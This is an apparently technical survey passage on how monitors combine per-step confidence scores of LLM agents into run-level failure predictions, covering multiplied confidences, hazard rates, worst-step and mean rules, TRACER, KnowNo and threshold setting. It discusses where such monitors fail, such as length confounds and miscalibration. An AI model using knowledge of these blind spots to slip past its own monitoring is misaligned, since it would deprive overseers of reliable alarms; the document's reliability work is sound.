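A monitor has no access to the hazards, so it multiplies step confidences instead. This works only if the confidences are accurate, because small errors compound quickly. If an agent takes 50 steps and states a confidence of 0.99 at each, but only 97% of the steps are right, its per-step calibration error is 0.02, which most teams would accept. Yet the stated confidences multiply to 0.61 and the true rates to 0.22, so the team expects 61 runs in 100 to succeed when only about 22 will.

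This affects the refund run less because the run is short. Its score of 0.47 is low mostly because of the 0.60 at step 4. Still, the confidences for the other nine steps, each at least 0.95, multiply to 0.78, so even if the agent were certain which headphones the customer meant, the run's score would be only slightly above a threshold of 0.7.

Each step's confidence must also be conditional on all earlier steps being right. Suppose the refund agent finds the right order in 90% of runs. Its check on the return period is right in 98% of those runs, but in only 50% of the runs where it has the wrong order open. Over all runs, the check is right 93.2% of the time, so a well-calibrated score that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of run will be 0.932. Multiplying gives 0.90 × 0.932 = 0.84, while the true chance that both steps are right is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88. The product is too low because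 it counts the same mistake twice, once when the agent opens the wrong order and again when that leads to a bad check.

A better prompt can't fully solve this, because a log often appears free of errors when it isn't. For example, a critic might give "prepare the refund" a 0.97 because the choice of headphones appears settled in the log.

A team could instead estimate the hazards from labelled runs, but it would soon run short of data, because it can estimate the hazard at a given step only from runs with no earlier mistake. If each step has a 3% hazard, a team that starts with 200 labelled runs has about 45 without a mistake by step 50, and would expect one or two of those to fail at that step.

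### Calibrated steps can still give the wrong product

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability of task success. In a two-step task, one hidden toss decides both steps, which succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the confidences are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

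For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing quantity is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The product can't be as far off when the steps are reliable. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, the product is 0.81 and the true probability that both succeed is between 0.80 and 0.90.

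Over many steps, the share of runs without a mistake can differ widely from the product of the step confidences. Suppose an agent does 100 runs of 50 steps each and gets 97% of the steps right, which leaves 150 wrong steps. If these are scattered at random, about 22 runs have no mistakes, as the product predicts. But the number of clean runs could be anywhere from 0, if every run has at least one wrong step, to 97, if all 150 fall in the same three runs. When mistakes are positively correlated, they cluster in fewer runs and leave more of the others clean, so the product is too low.

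Lin and colleagues also give a limit on how far the product can stray. Let pₖ be the share of all runs in which step k is right, and qₖ the share among runs with no earlier mistake, which equals 1 − λₖ. Then

| R − p₁p₂…pₙ | ≤ | q₂ − p₂ | + | q₃ − p₃ | + … + | qₙ − pₙ |

In words, the error is at most the sum of the differences that a clean record makes at each step. In the refund example above, a clean record raises the success of the return check from 0.932 to 0.98, a difference of 0.048, and the actual error was 0.043. Each difference depends on three things:

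qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here ρₖ is the correlation between step k being right and all earlier steps being right, and Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that all earlier steps are right. The last factor causes the difficulty in long runs because it grows as fewer runs remain error-free. It is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still error-free, 1 when half are, and 3 when 10% are. The same weak correlation therefore raises the limit more late in a run. With 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push the limit above 1, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The limit is useful mainly for short runs and for steps that barely affect one another.

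### Overconfidence and linked mistakes

Inflated step confidences make the product too high, while positively correlated mistakes across steps make it too low. These errors can partly cancel, so a team can't measure either one by comparing only the final product with the final success rate.

Lin and colleagues separated them in a test with chains of four questions, taken from either GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA (general knowledge). A chain succeeded if the model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered all four correctly. The model answered the questions either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition.

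| Questions | Share of right answers | Step calibration error | Chains that succeeded | Calibration error of the product | Correlation between mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K, separate | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA, shared | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

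The model's stated confidences ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, but it was right 73–79% of the time. After only four multiplications, step errors of 0.16 to 0.20 grew to chain errors of 0.36 to 0.53.

In the first row, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the true success rates was 0.372, and the fraction of chains that succeeded was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, and ignoring the correlation between mistakes lowered it by 0.048. In the second row, where mistakes were uncorrelated, multiplying the true rates gave 0.392, close to the actual 0.380. The error here came mostly from the stated confidences rather than from multiplying them, and a simple learned correction removed most of it.

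However, the test was bound to find little correlation, because the questions were unrelated and no answer fed into the next. Even the 0.09 in the first row only narrowly differs from zero, and it was the only positive result out of four.

The link is easier to see in the ALFWorld household chores, where each action changes what the agent can do next. Among Qwen3.5-9B's runs that lasted 20 steps, the product of the true step success rates was 0.490, but the fraction of runs with no wrong step was 0.622. At step 50 the figures were 0.139 and 0.274, so the product was about half the actual fraction. By then the theoretical limit on the error had grown to 0.757, more than five times the actual error.

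The link depended heavily on what counted as a right step. When any step that didn't move the agent further from the goal counted as right, the correlation with a clean record was 0.04 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is hard to distinguish from zero. When a step had to bring the agent closer to the goal, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.27. These figures compare repeated runs of the same game. Pooling all of Qwen's games under the looser definition doubled the correlation to 0.08, which suggests that some of the bunching happens because some games are harder than others.

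The stated confidences were also too low in ALFWorld, whereas in the question chains they were too high. Qwen's step confidence was on average 0.23 below the share of steps it got right in the first ten steps, and 0.31 below it in the last ten. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time but states a confidence of 0.74, ten stated confidences multiply to 0.05, while the true rates multiply to 0.74. So a team needs to measure its agent's confidences rather than assume they are too high.

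*Beyond pass@1* (2026) appears to contradict the claim that positively correlated mistakes make the product too low. It argues that they make performance on long tasks exponentially *worse* than independent mistakes would, citing success rates that fall faster with task length than independence would predict. But in the two-step formula, positive correlation raises the chance of success if each step's success rate stays fixed. Hazards that rise as the task goes on better explain the faster fall.

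Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own, can make the product too low for the same reason. If one mistake is enough to fail the run, later mistakes don't change the outcome, but they still lower the average step success rates. If the agent can repair its mistakes, though, making more of them does lower its chance of success.

### Retries and repairs

The calculation so far assumes that one wrong step makes the whole run fail, which is more accurate for some tasks than others. In ALFWorld it was nearly true, since few runs with a wrong step went on to succeed. But most of the successful command-line runs had recovered from an error, and a rule that treated each error as final would have counted them as failures.

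The product can't rise, because every factor is at most 1. Suppose the refund agent guesses at step 4, then asks the customer, who confirms the 40-dollar pair. The answer removes the doubt, but the 0.60 for the guess stays in the product for the rest of the run. Similarly, if the price look-up times out and the monitor scores that call at 0.05, the product can't get back above 0.05, no matter how many retries succeed.

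One remedy is to score *subtasks* instead of calls. The monitor assigns one factor to "knows the right price" and one to "knows the right headphones", however many attempts each took. When new evidence arrives, the monitor replaces the old factor. Changing the 0.60 to 0.98 after the customer's reply raises the refund run's final score from 0.47 to 0.76.

A retry needs its own estimate because it is less likely to succeed than a first attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder edits are more likely to fail the first time, so the drop does not prove that failure itself made the agent worse, but the cause matters less to a monitor than the lower success rate.

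Wang and colleagues also use a small model to show how much repair can matter. At each step a run is clean, damaged or lost. A clean run becomes damaged with probability 0.03, and a damaged run is lost with probability 0.05. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs are not lost after 100 steps. If it repairs a damaged run with probability 0.25 per step, the figure is about 60%. The plain product uses only the 3% error rate, so it gives 0.05 in both cases. The probabilities are invented, but a team could estimate its own from labelled runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a fuller model of this kind to agent logs and defines reliability as the chance that a run succeeds within a given number of steps.

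### Long runs and the geometric mean

If every step has a confidence of 0.97, the product falls below a threshold of 0.7 and triggers an alarm at step 12, whatever the agent is doing. At 0.99 per step, this happens at step 36. This is partly reasonable because a longer run has more chances to fail, but the number of steps also depends on how the software divides the work. Fetching an order, its price and its payment method in one call multiplies the product by 0.97, while fetching them in three calls multiplies it by 0.91.

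Run length can also make the product look better at predicting failure than it is. If failing runs tend to be long, any score that falls with every step will rank them low, even if the step confidences themselves don't help predict failure. On Qwen's ALFWorld runs, the product ranked runs no better than a count of the steps.

The usual correction for length is the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of the n step confidences. If every step has a confidence of 0.97, a two-step run and a 50-step run both score 0.97. This removes the automatic penalty for length, but the score then leaves out the real risk that extra steps add. If those confidences are accurate and the steps are independent, the two-step run has a 94% chance of success and the 50-step run has a 22% chance.

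The geometric mean also dilutes a single bad step, which matters more for the refund agent. Its run scores 0.93, and the confidence at step 4 would have to drop below 0.04 for the score to fall below the 0.7 threshold. Unlike the product, the geometric mean also doesn't estimate the run's chance of success.

Readers should check whether a paper uses the product or the geometric mean. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the name "product" for the geometric mean.

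### Does the hazard stay constant?

A team that could assume a constant hazard would need to estimate only one number. The best-known evidence for a constant hazard comes from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks measured by how long a person needs to complete them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then decay exponentially, with a half-life equal to the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

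This model predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He also judged that the decay curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. One advantage of measuring length in human time instead of calls is that it doesn't depend on how the software splits up the work.

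In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, in which a number k describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is lower. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord warned that the data were little guide to high reliability, because the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit them about equally well, but the Weibull curve puts the task length for 99% success at a twentieth of what METR's gives.

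But the hazard can appear to fall even when no task's hazard does, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. Average success is 63% on ten-minute tasks and 47% on twenty-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, 63% at ten minutes would imply 39% at twenty. The hazard seems to fall because the longer tasks that still succeed are mostly those with the 1% risk.

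Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. If tasks differ in difficulty by a fixed multiplier, the k within each task can be any value at or above the fitted one. So a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task help because they show how much of the variation lies between tasks. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to measure this, the median k for 20 models was about 1.5, which means a *rising* hazard. For nine of the ten strongest models, the data ruled out a constant or falling hazard. This result is fragile, because with only the tasks that people had been timed on, the data could not rule those out for any of the ten. It also assumes that the opening steps of a long task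 are as hard as those of a short one.

Zhao tested that last assumption. The model Qwen3-8B had to calculate a chain of numbers, each from the one before, using coefficients from two lists. Some tasks had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued. Three further experiments, one with the larger model gpt-oss-20b, also found this drop in accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer coefficient lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

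These were arithmetic puzzles without tools, but they suggest that step success rates from short runs may not hold in long ones. If the shop measures its agent on ten-step refunds and multiplies those step success rates to estimate its success on a 40-step dispute over several orders, the estimate may well be too high. Zhao also found that error rates returned to the level of the short task when the model started afresh at step 25 with the correct intermediate result. An agent may benefit from a similar fresh start if someone or something has checked the result it starts from.

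### When to multiply

Multiplying the step confidences suits short processes with a fixed sequence of steps, where a wrong step can't be undone and separate checks keep one mistake from causing the next. The refund agent nearly fits this description between opening the account and sending the money. It takes seven steps, the payment may be final, and the shop needs a probability to weigh the cost of a wrong refund against a reviewer's time.

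Before relying on the product, the shop should compare the step confidences with labelled steps from runs of similar length and correct any that are off. Once the confidences are accurate, the product will usually be too low if mistakes still tend to occur together. The shop will then send some correct refunds to a reviewer, which takes time but doesn't cause wrong payments. Uncorrected, inflated confidences are more dangerous because they can make the product too high and let bad runs through without review.

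For runs of 50 steps, or agents that often retry and repair, the product of the step confidences is a poor estimate of success, even when the confidences are good. A shop with enough labelled runs can learn directly how step scores relate to final success. Otherwise, it can still multiply confidences over a handful of subtasks, using one up-to-date confidence for each thing that has to be right before the agent sends the money.

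## Take the worst steps, or the average

A monitor can also combine step confidences without multiplying them, commonly by one of five fixed rules. The *lowest confidence* is the score of the least certain step. Papers that score uncertainty call this rule the maximum. The *mean of the worst k%* averages the lowest-scoring k% of steps, and always includes at least one step. The *plain mean* averages all the steps. The *first-step* and *last-step* rules use only the first or last score.

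The table applies each rule to the refund run, with k set to 25 and the number of steps rounded down.

| Rule | Score before step 8 | Score for the whole run | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | One decisive mistake |
| Mean of the worst 25% | 0.60 | 0.78 | A short bad stretch |
| Plain mean | 0.92 | 0.94 | Slow drift |
| First step | 0.99 | 0.99 | A task that was too hard or unclear from the start |
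| Last step | 0.97 | 0.99 | Trouble that the agent has noticed by then |

The score for the worst 25% changes because of rounding. A quarter of seven steps rounds down to one, so before step 8 the score is just step 4's score. A quarter of eight steps is two, so after step 8 the score also includes the 0.95 from step 3. With a threshold of 0.7, the alarm would start at step 4 and stop after step 8, when the money had just gone out.

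Although the problem began with the customer's request, the first-step rule misses it because the score for step 1 covers only opening the account. None of the five rules catches looping unless the step score accounts for repetition.

If a run succeeds only when every step is right, and the confidences are accurate, the lowest confidence is an upper limit on the run's chance of success. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities. For the refund run, the limits are 0.35 and 0.60, and the product of 0.47 lies between them. The plain mean is the expected share of right steps, not the chance that the run succeeds, so a run with nine right steps out of ten may still send the wrong amount.

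Each rule therefore needs its own threshold. If successful refund runs usually average 0.97 before step 8, a mean of 0.92 is a warning sign, even though it is far above 0.7.

### False alarms grow with length

The lowest-confidence rule raises an alarm if any step falls below the threshold, so a longer run has more chances to trigger one by accident. Suppose 1% of the steps in successful runs fall below the threshold. If these steps are scattered at random, the share of successful runs of n steps that trigger a false alarm is

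1 − 0.99ⁿ

The rate is about 10% for runs of 10 steps, 39% for 50 steps and 63% for 100. It is lower if the low scores cluster in a few runs, but it still grows with run length.

One remedy is to lower the threshold for longer runs. To keep false alarms to 5% of successful runs, a team can let 0.51% of steps fall below the threshold in ten-step runs, but only 0.10% in 50-step runs. The team would need several thousand steps from successful runs to estimate a threshold that only one step in a thousand falls below.

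Setting the threshold from whole runs is usually easier. The team takes past successful runs of similar length, notes the lowest confidence score in each, and finds the value that 5% of those scores fall below. This also accounts for low scores clustering within a run. If that value were 0.72 for ten-step refunds and 0.55 for 40-step disputes, a lowest score of 0.60 would stop a refund but not a dispute. During a live run, the team doesn't know how many steps there will be, so it has to group runs by type of task or use a test designed for repeated checking.

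The mean of the worst k% also reduces the effect of length, because the number of steps it averages grows with the length of the run. But averaging more steps dilutes a single bad one. In a 50-step run, the worst 20% are ten steps. If one scores 0.60 and the other nine score 0.95, their mean is 0.915.

### An early robot planner

The robot planner KnowNo, described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), was an early system that set its threshold from whole runs. A language model proposed four possible next actions, added "an option not listed here", and gave each option a probability. The robot kept the options whose probability was above the threshold. If exactly one remained, the robot carried it out; otherwise it asked a person.

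To set the threshold, the researchers labelled the correct option at every step of 400 example tasks. They scored each task by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. For a target success rate of 75%, the threshold is roughly the 100th lowest of the 400 scores (they made it slightly stricter to allow for luck in the choice of examples). About three quarters of new tasks should then score above the threshold, which means the correct option survives at every step. The method is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out its actions.

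In 50 trials with a real robot arm that sorted three toy food items, the robot's plans were right 76% of the time with help, compared with 41% without it. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, close to the 93% expected if each of three steps independently had a 58% chance of a request. So a threshold set from whole runs can control the failure rate, but longer runs are still more likely to need a person.

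### TRACER

TRACER is a recent method built around the worst steps. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (*TRACER*, 2026) tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The method first calculates up to four signals at each step, with higher values meaning more risk.

1. *Surprise* is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens, leaving out common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens.
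2. *Repetition* compares the agent's message with its recent ones. It multiplies similarity in meaning by the share of words in common, so that asking the same question about two different orders doesn't count as a loop.
3. *Tool mismatch* is the difference in meaning between the agent's action and the result that comes back.
4. *User mismatch* is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

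TRACER multiplies the last three signals by fixed weights and takes the largest of the four as the risk of the step. It then combines the steps with a second weight, w:

run score = (1 − w) × mean of the worst k% + w × worst step

We can apply this formula to the refund run by using 1 minus each step's confidence as its risk and setting k to 20 and w to 0.5. The two worst steps have risks of 0.40 and 0.05, which average 0.225. The run score is 0.5 × 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.40 ≈ 0.31. A single bad step counts heavily, but the score also rises if several steps are bad.

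The actual signals might not catch the refund agent's mistake. Surprise leaves out numbers, so an unlikely refund amount would not raise it. The tool mismatch might also be low, because a request for the 40-dollar pair would return a record of that pair.

The tests covered three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) on airline, retail and telecom tasks. TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, and it beat the best of four other methods by 0.04 to 0.20 in all nine combinations of model and domain. Its AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 using only the agent's signals and 0.60 using only the user's.

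Tayebati and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the four signals. Taking the largest worked best in all nine cases, but adding them up was nearly as good, with an average score of 0.70. The difference was 0.03 or less in eight of the nine cases.

In the reported results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER also crossed its alarm threshold in the first fifth of the run in 68% of failed airline runs and 97% of failed retail and telecom runs. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't measure false alarms, and a monitor that raised an alarm at step 1 of every run would score 100%. In retail, TRACER's AUROC over whole runs was 0.67, and a score with that AUROC that flags 97% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successes. Unless the early scores rank runs better than the whole-run scores do, many of the early alarms would interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

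### Do failures come from a few critical steps?

TRACER assumes that a step's hazard is at most a constant times its measured risk, and that the risks outside the worst k% add up to little. The chance of failure is then at most the constant times the sum of all the step risks. With a constant of 1, this limit is 0.65 for the refund run, with 0.45 from the two worst steps and 0.20 from the other eight. But in a 50-step run where 40 ordinary steps have a risk of 0.03 each, those steps alone add up to 1.2, so the limit is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The second assumption is therefore much harder to meet in long runs.

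The experiments do not directly compare the worst steps with a plain mean over all steps. They compare ways to combine signals only within a single step. They also do not compare the worst-step score with the number of steps, although a worst-step score tends to rise as a run gets longer. Tayebati and colleagues tuned TRACER's weights, k and w on labelled runs, whereas most of the competing methods have nothing similar to tune, so some of TRACER's advantage may come from this tuning.

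Labels of decisive mistakes don't resolve the question either, because by definition they mark one per failed run. Even if a single step ruined the run, the monitor can only find it if its score is unusual at that step. The score was not unusual at Llama-3.1-8B's first errors in ALFWorld, and some of the failed runs there had no wrong step. Looking for a few critical steps makes more sense for the refund agent, whose runs are short and whose main risk is one bad decision.

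### Token probabilities on four sets of tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, directly compared four rules for combining the step scores in a run: taking the first score, the mean, the lowest score or the last score. They ran five models on the three τ²-bench domains and on 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark, and tried to predict whether one run of each task would succeed. They applied each rule to three step scores based on token probabilities, which produced 240 AUROC values.

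The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, with each step scored by the product of the token probabilities in its action. Averaging these scores over the run gave an AUROC of 0.725. Using only the first step's score on the same runs gave 0.228, which means that runs with a confident first step were more likely to fail.

The same rule can also help on one type of task and hurt on another. With gpt-4o-mini and a length-corrected version of the score, the lowest step gave 0.72 on retail but 0.24 on telecom. A team that chose this rule on retail tasks would do worse on telecom than by picking runs at random. When Bouchard and Chauhan set aside the least confident telecom runs, the remaining runs succeeded less often than if they had set runs aside at random.

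Of the 240 values, 91 were below 0.5. Scores with no information would fall below 0.5 about half the time, so this count alone does not show that the scores are reversed. Stronger evidence is that the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.5 in 21 cases, compared with about six expected by chance. Fifteen of the 21 were in telecom.

Choosing a better rule had limited benefit. Across the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, the best fixed choice of score and rule averaged 0.53. Picking the best rule for each combination in hindsight raised this to 0.62. Counting the agent's turns and predicting success for shorter runs averaged 0.66 across the same combinations. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the turn count reached 0.81, compared with 0.725 for the mean. These counts come from finished runs, though, and a live monitor can count only the steps taken so far.

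The study also compared token probabilities with other kinds of signal. The table shows the average AUROC of the best score of each kind and the highest AUROC any of them reached.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model judges its own run | One call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between the actions of several runs | Three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
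| Agreement between their final messages | Three more runs and a small language model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| A second model judges whether their outcomes match | Three more runs and three calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages are somewhat optimistic, because they use whichever score turned out best for each model and set of tasks. This favours signals with many variants. Token probabilities had far more variants than self-judgement, which had two, and still did worse.

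A live monitor can't wait for other runs to finish, so having the model judge its own run is more practical than measuring agreement across runs. It takes one call and needs no combining rule, because the model reads the whole transcript and gives a single score. But this method can be unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B's judgements had an AUROC of 0.23 on airline tasks, although only ten of its runs there succeeded.

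### Branching reasoning in coding runs

*GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much an agent's reasoning varies. At each turn, it samples the model's reasoning another 14 times from the same history, splits each sample into small steps, and merges the steps that mean the same thing. This produces a graph of the paths the reasoning could take. Each point in the graph gets a value based on its token probabilities and passes a tenth of its total to the next point. The sum at the end of the graph is the turn's uncertainty, which rises when the reasoning branches more or the wording is less certain.

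They tested it with Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on real software problems from SWE-bench and shorter coding tasks from InterCode. The table gives the average AUROC of six rules on SWE-bench Verified and on the database queries in InterCode Spider.

| Rule | SWE-bench, Qwen3.5 | SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | Spider, Qwen3.5 | Spider, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
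| Last turn | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the first 25% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean of the last 25% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the worst 25% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mean of all turns | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The study covered ten combinations of benchmark and model family, across five benchmarks. The mean of all turns was best in seven of them and the worst 25% in three. The two rules were within 0.02 of each other in all but one. These results suggest that a few critical turns did not cause most failures, because the worst 25% should then have had a clear lead, especially in SWE-bench runs of around 40 turns. Failed runs tended to be more uncertain than successful ones through most of their length, especially in the first tenth and the last quarter.

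The best rule differed between models, which the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, the mean of the first 25% of turns was best for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the mean of all turns. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the first 25% gave only 0.61, and the worst 25% was best at 0.75.

Sampling every turn of a 40-turn run takes 560 extra samples, while scoring only the first turn takes 14. First-turn scoring had an overall AUROC of 0.66, against 0.75 for the mean of all turns, though Liang and colleagues describe the results as comparable. On SWE-bench Lite with Qwen3.5, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

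Here the choice of signal mattered more than the rule for combining turns. The best of ten existing signals, averaged over all turns, had an AUROC of 0.58. Replacing it with the branching measure, still averaged over all turns, raised the AUROC by 0.17, while switching from the first turn to all turns added 0.09.

### Stated confidence and unclear requests

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about stated confidence. It compared three ways of asking an agent how sure it is. In the simplest, the agent states its confidence at each step without seeing its earlier answers. The second keeps those answers in the agent's context. The third also asks for a separate score of how unclear the user's request is. The experiments used five models and 100 tasks from each benchmark. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld.

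| Method | Last step | Mean | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers not kept | 0.849 | 0.645 | 0.712 | 0.909 |
| Earlier answers kept | 0.949 | 0.759 | 0.749 | 0.962 |
| Kept, with a score for the request | 0.940 | 0.639 | 0.616 | 0.900 |

Changing the rule moved a given method's AUROC by up to 0.32, while changing the method under a given rule moved it by at most 0.13. A paper could therefore make one method look better than another just by pairing it with a more favourable rule.

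The best rule also changed with the benchmark. For GPT-5.1, the last step or the mean was best on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On REAL, a set of simulated websites, the mean was best for two of the three methods. The lowest confidence was best in only one of the nine combinations of method and benchmark.

The product did well on ALFWorld for a reason that has little to do with confidence. When the study replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, the product still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. Dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs on ALFWorld are longer, so the product was again acting mainly as a count of the steps. (These results fit a plain product rather than the geometric mean in the paper's formula, because the geometric mean of random numbers barely changes with length.)

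The separate score for the request addresses the refund agent's actual problem. If this score reaches 0.5 at any step, the agent has to ask the user for details, so it applies a worst-step rule during the run. To test this, the study removed details from half the tasks on WebShop and ALFWorld and calculated the F1 score, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the unclear tasks and few of the clear ones. The average F1 was 0.68 on ALFWorld and 0.46 on WebShop. Agents that gave only a confidence score averaged 0.50 and 0.21 if they could see their earlier answers, and 0.39 and 0.18 if they couldn't.

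Results varied widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the unclear ALFWorld tasks, and 94% of the tasks it asked about were in fact unclear. On WebShop those figures were 11% and 27%. The extra question also seems to distract the agent. GPT-5.1's success rate on REAL was 32% with the simplest method and 19% with the request score, although the average drop across all models and benchmarks was less than two percentage points. A shop would have to check that getting a better question about the headphones doesn't reduce the number of successful refunds elsewhere.

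### Why the studies favour different rules

The best rule differs partly because the signals behave differently over a run. TRACER takes the largest of four signals at each step, which preserves sudden peaks, so a rule based on the worst steps suits it. The branching measure is higher through most of a failed run, so averaging removes noise without losing much. An agent that can see the confidence it stated earlier can take it into account at the last step, which may be why the last step's confidence did well on ALFWorld.

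Run length explains some of the rest. A longer run tends to have a lower minimum confidence, so the lowest-confidence rule works better when failed runs are longer than successful ones. This fits the reversal that Bouchard and Chauhan found with gpt-4o-mini. On retail tasks, its failed runs averaged 15.7 turns and its successful ones 11.1, and the lowest-confidence rule had an AUROC of 0.72. On telecom tasks, its failed runs were shorter, averaging 14.1 turns against 16.1, and the rule's AUROC was 0.24. Length can't explain all of this, because counting turns on telecom gave an AUROC of 0.40, much closer to chance.

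The comparisons also scored finished runs, which makes the last-step rule look better than it would during a run. By the end, the agent's uncertainty may reflect that it has already failed to find the item or complete the purchase. But before step 8 of the refund run, the latest score indicates only that the agent prepared the payment properly.

Some of the differences are probably due to chance. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, and gpt-4o-mini succeeded on 12 of them. With so few successes, a new sample could easily change which rule ranks first.

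### Choosing a rule on held-out runs

Because the best rule depends on the model, the signal and the task, a team has to choose it on its own runs.

1. Collect runs with known outcomes from the current agent. In Bouchard and Chauhan's results, the typical margin of error for an AUROC was 0.10 when the rarer outcome occurred at least 20 times, and 0.17 when it occurred less often. A team that wants to tell similar rules apart needs far more than 20 failures.
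2. Divide the runs into one group for choosing the rule and another for testing it. Keep repeated attempts at the same task in the same group.
3. Cut each run off where the monitor has to decide. For the refund agent, this means using only steps 1 to 7.
4. Pick two or three rules that suit the failures found in labelled runs, and fix k before looking at the results. If most bad refunds come from one wrong choice, start with the lowest confidence and use the plain mean as a comparison.
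5. Calculate the AUROC of each rule and of the number of steps so far. Repeat the comparison among runs of similar length, and drop any rule whose advantage disappears. If a rule scores well below 0.5, don't simply reverse it unless new runs show the same pattern.
6. Draw tasks at random with replacement, calculate the difference in AUROC between two rules, and repeat this about a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences include zero, keep the simpler rule.
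7. Set the threshold from successful runs of similar length, according to how many false alarms the reviewers can accept.
8. Check the chosen rule and threshold once on the test group. Repeat the whole procedure after a change of model, tools or type of task.

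## Learn the combination from labelled runs

A team that knows how its past runs ended can fit the combining rule to those runs instead of choosing it in advance. Fitting gives more weight to the steps and summaries that best predict failure. It can also capture *interactions*, where the meaning of one signal depends on another. In the refund run, a low score at step 4 is less worrying if the agent then asks the customer which pair they meant. Fitting also corrects overconfidence by tying scores to how often runs with those scores succeeded.

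### A regression on four summaries

The simplest learned rule is a *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Reasonable inputs to start with are the lowest, mean, and last step confidences, and the trend (here, the last minus the first).

z = b₀ + b₁ × lowest + b₂ × mean + b₃ × last + b₄ × trend

success estimate = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

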